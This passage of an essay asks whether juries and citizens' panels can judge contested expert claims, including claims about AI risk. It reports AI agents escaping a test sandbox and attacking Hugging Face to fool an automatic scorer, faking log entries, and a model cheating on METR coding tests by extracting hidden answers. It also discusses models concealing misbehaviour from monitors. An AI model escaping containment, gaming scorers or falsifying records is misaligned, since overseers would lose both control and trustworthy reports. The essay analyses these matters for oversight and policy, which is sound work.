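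If jurors do better than voters, governments could give some political decisions to groups that work like juries. Somin describes several proposals. Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin would encourage all voters to attend a day of presentations and discussion before each election. Ethan Leib would create a new branch of government in which randomly chosen citizens help make laws. Jamie Whyte would have twelve random voters in each district spend a week with the candidates and then choose the winner. Several countries have tried a more modest version, the citizens' assembly, in which a government invites perhaps a hundred randomly chosen people to hear experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations.

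Somin calls the record of juries in complex trials "a cautionary tale" for anyone who wants to use juries to decide policy on a large scale. Jurors struggle most when experts disagree, and policy juries would often hear from partisan experts. They would also face broader and more ideological questions than trial jurors do. Somin cites an experiment with a citizens' jury in Wales, whose members reportedly gave scientists' testimony too much weight. He also cites a 2001 survey by the economist Kip Viscusi, in which people deciding hypothetical injury cases punished companies for analysing the risks in advance. A policy jury with the same attitude would discourage companies from checking whether their products are safe.

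These are good reasons to expect a policy jury to do worse than an ordinary trial jury. But the alternative is often an election or a referendum, and by Somin's own reasoning a policy jury should do better than either. Each of a hundred jurors has a real chance of affecting the result, and all of them hear the same evidence. A jury that considers a single question also keeps much of a trial's narrow focus. Somin's argument is strongest against proposals like Whyte's, in which a few people would have to judge a candidate's position on everything. He accepts that policy juries might suit small, specific decisions, and he favours experiments in local government.

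Supporters of sortition, or choosing decision-makers by lottery, also dispute Somin's diagnosis. In a reply to him, the blog Equality by Lot argues that ignorance is only the second most important problem with the current system, after the difficulty millions of people have in setting an agenda together. This is a fair criticism of elections, but someone must also choose a citizens' assembly's question and its experts. In a trial, each side calls its own witnesses, whereas an assembly's organiser could invite only one side's scientists and mislead members who had no means of checking what they heard.

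Defenders of citizens' assemblies often cite Ireland, where ninety-nine randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 discussing the country's constitutional ban on abortion and hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. Of those who voted, 64% wanted the law to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban, so the assembly's conclusion was close to what the public would accept.

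Another common example is America in One Room, which Fishkin and his colleagues organised in Texas in 2019. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive issues, with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators. Afterwards, Republicans and Democrats were closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most, while a comparison group that stayed at home changed much less.

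These examples answer Somin's worry about ideology better than his worry about experts. They suggest that people with opposing politics can listen to each other and change their minds, at least under careful moderation. But abortion is mainly a moral question, and most of the Texas proposals also depended partly on values. Neither event tested whether ordinary citizens can tell which of two scientists is right.

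## Judging contested claims about AI risk

Technical claims about AI risk can concern what an AI system did and why, what a test of a system shows, or what AI will do. Jurors often have to decide what happened and whether a test was sound, but seldom have to predict the effects of a new technology.

| Claim about AI | Recent dispute | Nearest question at trial |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and why | Why AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 | Specific causation |
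| What a test shows | Whether a model can do 11-hour or 270-hour tasks | Whether a study's method was sound |
| What will happen | Whether AI will surpass people within years or decades | No close counterpart |

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The test, called ExploitGym, required the agents to break into software through a specified weakness and return a hidden piece of data, or "flag", as proof. About 700 agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

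The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote the report after six days at OpenAI. Many press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. But the researchers found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of finding each other on an improvised message board. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags.

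The press explanation was partly right. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents joined the attack to find solutions to their own tasks, or to get shared passwords and equipment.

This dispute resembles specific causation, because it concerns what caused one event. A jury would also want to know why the agents were looking for a way to cheat. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. By the same arithmetic as for the solvents, a hard task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. But agents with hard tasks may also have run for longer, which would have given them more time to write messages. Daniel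 could spot this confound as easily as he understood the point about the printers' ages.

Jurors could also understand the main weaknesses of the investigation. The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most far too long to read, so they relied on other AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the records contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, although the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered and agreed with the researchers on seven questions to answer. Those questions did not cover how training had produced agents that would behave this way, which a jury would need to know to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

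It is harder to tell whether an agent's written reasoning reveals the cause of its behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models hints to exam questions. When the models used a hint, one mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and the other 39%. Newer models may differ, but a jury would need an expert to explain why an agent's own words might not show what caused its behaviour.

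### One test with three answers

METR often summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

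METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on how it scores the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves three fairly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the researcher discards the four tasks on which it cheated.

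METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

This dispute is about method, like a dispute over what counts as a case of kidney disease. The right way to score the cheating depends on what people want to know. A company that wants software written properly should count it as a failure. Someone worried about what a model could do if it ignored its instructions has more reason to take the cheating into account. But finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have done 270 hours of work.

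Ordinary people can understand this once someone explains it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the three estimates to general readers in a few sentences. The greater danger is that people will hear only one. Someone can quote 270 hours to alarm people or 11 hours to reassure them, and listeners can't tell from either figure alone that the other exists.

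### Forecasts and their definitions

Experts also disagree by decades about when AI will surpass people, partly because they are predicting different things. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When researchers were asked instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too, so much of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording.

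Other forecasts differ partly because some date the invention of a technology and others date its effects. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI systems overtake human AI researchers within about two years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Both could be partly right if AI became very capable in the laboratory long before most businesses changed how they worked. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could escape human control as quickly as it does in the scenario, so agreeing on which to date would not end the dispute.

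In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues studied why such disagreements persist. They asked eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. After the two groups spent eight weeks reading and discussing the issue, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Everyone was answering the same question, so different definitions can't explain the gap.

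Trials do involve some predictions. A jury may have to estimate how much an injured person would have earned, and the jurors in the asbestos case had to predict how the plaintiffs' illness would develop. But experts can base those predictions on records of thousands of earlier workers or patients. AI forecasters have no records of earlier civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves, so they have to argue from computing trends or looser historical comparisons. Jurors have no experience of choosing between such arguments. The outcome may also come too late to help anyone judge which forecasters to trust.

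### When a 10% chance is enough

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A plaintiff who showed only a 10% chance that a solvent had made him ill would lose under the preponderance standard. But a 10% chance of catastrophe may be a good reason to take precautions.

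The preponderance standard suits most lawsuits because the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. Wrongly making a company pay $1 million costs it about as much as wrongly denying $1 million costs a victim, so the court sides with whichever claim is more likely to be true. Precautions against a catastrophe are different. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. It is worth taking if the chance of the disaster is above:

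$1 billion ÷ $100 billion = 1%

If the measure worked only half the time, the chance would have to be above 2%. If it worked every time but cost $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 20%, so a 10% risk would not justify it.

Courts already use this reasoning in negligence cases. Learned Hand, who had asked in 1901 how jurors could judge between experts, set it out as a federal appeals judge in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. He wrote that an owner is careless not to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. A jury can therefore find that a company should have guarded against a 10% risk, because jurors need only think it more likely than not that the precaution was reasonable, not that an accident was likely. However, a negligence jury usually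 considers the question after someone has been hurt, whereas citizens have to consider it in advance.

For this decision, a disagreement between experts matters only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 5% and another at 50%, both estimates justify the $1 billion measure, so nobody has to choose between them. The dispute between the worried group and the sceptics does matter, because their estimates are 20% and 0.12%.

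In court, calling an opposing expert can be enough to defeat a plaintiff, because a tie between experts favours the defendant. A tie doesn't help the opponents of a precaution against AI risk in the same way. A citizen who gives equal weight to risk estimates of 20% and 0.12% arrives at about 10%, and should still support the precaution.

Even someone who gave the worried group only a one in ten chance of being right would arrive at an estimate of about 2%. The same arithmetic could justify expensive precautions against almost anything, as long as one expert named an alarming number. Citizens therefore still need to judge whether a forecast has any sound basis. They also have to consider all the downsides of a precaution. Delaying AI, for example, might also delay medical treatments.

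### What jurors have and the public lacks

No judge checks the reliability of claims about AI before the public hears them. Under Rule 702, a judge might well exclude METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, since METR does not consider them robust, but anyone can quote them in a newspaper or a speech. On the other hand, citizens have no reason to assume, as jurors may, that someone has vetted what they hear.

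The word "independent" might create the same false confidence. METR warns readers not to treat its test as formal oversight, because OpenAI had to approve the post about the test and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR adds that it understood the review to cover only confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report on Hugging Face. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR seems to agree at least in part. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root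 cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review such investigations, run the models involved and study the training data.

Many of the people who know most about the leading AI systems work for the companies that build them. Experts in court are also paid by an interested party, but a plaintiff can demand a company's documents and question its staff under oath. METR's researchers had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about how to write the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

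Citizens can reasonably give less weight to what a company's employees say about its products, much as jurors do with a paid witness. But if citizens ignored everyone with ties to AI companies, they would not hear from most of the people who have seen the evidence.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than most evidence in court. The Bendectin studies were as relevant in 1991 as in 1985, because the drug had not changed. On 26 June 2026, METR wrote that it was reassured by OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour in its models, partly because the company monitored them extensively. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. METR was describing models that OpenAI's staff were using, while the attack came from models under test, but a citizen who had relied on METR's assessment in June would still have needed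 to reconsider it by August.

METR said that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This is logical, but it means that a drop in observed misbehaviour could indicate either a safer model or a more deceptive one. A layperson can't tell which without knowing how well the tests detect hidden misbehaviour, and specialists are still trying to find that out.

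Unlike jurors, citizens don't have to hear both sides. Experiments in which AI models argue opposite sides of a question suggest that hearing both can help, but a person who follows only alarmed or only dismissive commentators may never hear the other side's best reply.

### Citizens' panels on AI

Citizens' panels can provide some of what the public lacks, since their members hear experts and discuss what they learn. Meta, which makes AI chatbots, held one of the largest with Stanford University in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people from four countries discussed how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). They read briefing papers, talked in small groups and questioned panels of competing experts. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions.

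| Country | Participants | Thought AI had a positive impact, before | After | Had used a chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants liked AI slightly more afterwards in every country. The arguments they heard may have persuaded them, or they may have come to like AI more by using a chatbot, which many did for the first time between the two surveys. Only 39% of the people invited took part to the end, and they may have been more open to AI than the rest.

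The forum provides a little evidence about learning. Agreement with the well-established fact that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, but by only 3.9 in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil. This resembles the DNA experiment, in which deliberation helped jurors with some of the facts that the experts agreed on. Participants also became less likely to believe that chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically. We can't tell whether that was an improvement, because experts dispute this forecast.

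Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI in November 2025. The organisers had invited 7,000 randomly selected people to answer a survey. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend, and the organisers chose the forty from this group. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the participants agreed on twenty proposals, including a federal office for AI and labels for work made by people. They also viewed AI more favourably afterwards.

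The members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11. But the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university, had organised and partly funded the assembly, and Marcel Salathé from the center gave the introduction to AI and spoke again the next day. One of the assembly's proposals was long-term funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. That may be a good idea, and other speakers also took part. Still, a court would not let one side's expert teach the jury the basics without giving the other side a chance to reply. The high rating shows that the members trusted the organisers, but they had little way of noticing if something important was missing.

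In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the introduction to its proposals, the assembly called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions, but none of the twenty proposals dealt directly with a system that escapes control. We therefore learn little about how well its members could have judged that risk.

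A controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, also found that people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after they learned about specific uses. People can support using AI and still want it regulated. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a citizens' jury of twenty-four people called for strong legislation on AI in health care. The jury was organised by a group representing patients, science and industry. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum, backed by companies including Meta and Microsoft, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants were cautious about agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them if a person had to approve each action.

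Most of these panels considered what people want from AI, not which expert is right about it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for algorithms used in decisions about jobs, health care and housing. In another forum, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people in five countries discussed how proactive and humanlike AI agents should be. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked people about privacy and other rules for AI glasses. Citizens can answer such questions well because they know what they value, but their answers don't show whether they could spot a flawed forecast.

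*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups' opinions tended to move towards positions that members had supported aloud, particularly those they had justified well. Arguments that were new to the discussion had no such extra effect. These findings suggest that people respond to reasons, but a well-justified argument can still rest on a false claim that nobody in the room can check.

### Juries that have judged software

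Juries have recently decided a few cases about software that are closer to the dispute over Hugging Face. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts included the engineering professor Missy Cummings, who criticised Tesla's safeguards against driver misuse. Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

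In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors could divide the blame, so they did not have to fully accept one expert's account. They also saw evidence that the public might never have seen. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer.

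In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child and harmed her mental health. The companies blamed difficulties in her family, so the jurors, much like those in a toxic injury trial, had to decide both whether such platforms can harm a child and whether they had harmed her.

In the best-known chatbot case, a Florida mother blamed the company Character.AI for her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury reached a verdict.

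The verdicts against Tesla and the platforms show that jurors can work through a dispute over software when it is tied to one person's injury and a court has made the evidence available, but neither jury had to predict what a more powerful system would do. The verdicts also don't measure how accurate juries are, because nobody knows the correct answers.

### What a slowdown would add

Some people want to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI, partly to give society time to decide what to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developing such AI would be safe and "strong public buy-in". The first condition resembles Cheng's rule for courts, since citizens would rely on what a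 whole field believes, but the second requires the public to form its own view.

Extra time could help with the scientific condition. The first large studies of breast implants came out three years after the Hopkins verdict, and a jury that had waited for them would have had much better evidence. METR's researchers had only six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they did not fully trust. With six months, they could have checked far more of the records themselves.

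However, a slowdown could also delay some evidence, because researchers may be unable to learn how a more powerful system behaves until someone builds it. Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the views of the worried forecasters and the sceptics. More time might help if it produced new evidence, but probably not if both groups just repeated the same arguments.

More time alone would do even less for public understanding. Juries kept reaching opposite verdicts about Bendectin after nearly all of the research had been published. Somin and Brennan argue that voters learn so little because one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, and that would still be true if AI developed at half the speed. Jurors learn about a case because a court makes them listen to both sides and then discuss the evidence. This usually takes days or weeks, and governments could arrange something similar without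 slowing AI.

Slower AI development would still make such hearings more useful. Suppose a government needs six months to select a citizens' panel, prepare the evidence and hold the discussions, but new systems make the evidence out of date after four. The panel's advice would arrive too late. If slower development kept the evidence current for a year, the advice would be useful for six months. A permanent panel could provide part of this benefit by cutting the preparation time. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for one in the United Kingdom.

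A slowdown would give a panel more time, but the panel would also need the power to obtain AI companies' records. If the companies could still choose which records outsiders saw, the panel would have to judge what happened at a company like OpenAI from evidence the company had selected. A jury in a lawsuit against the same company would hear from experts who had been able to demand the other records.
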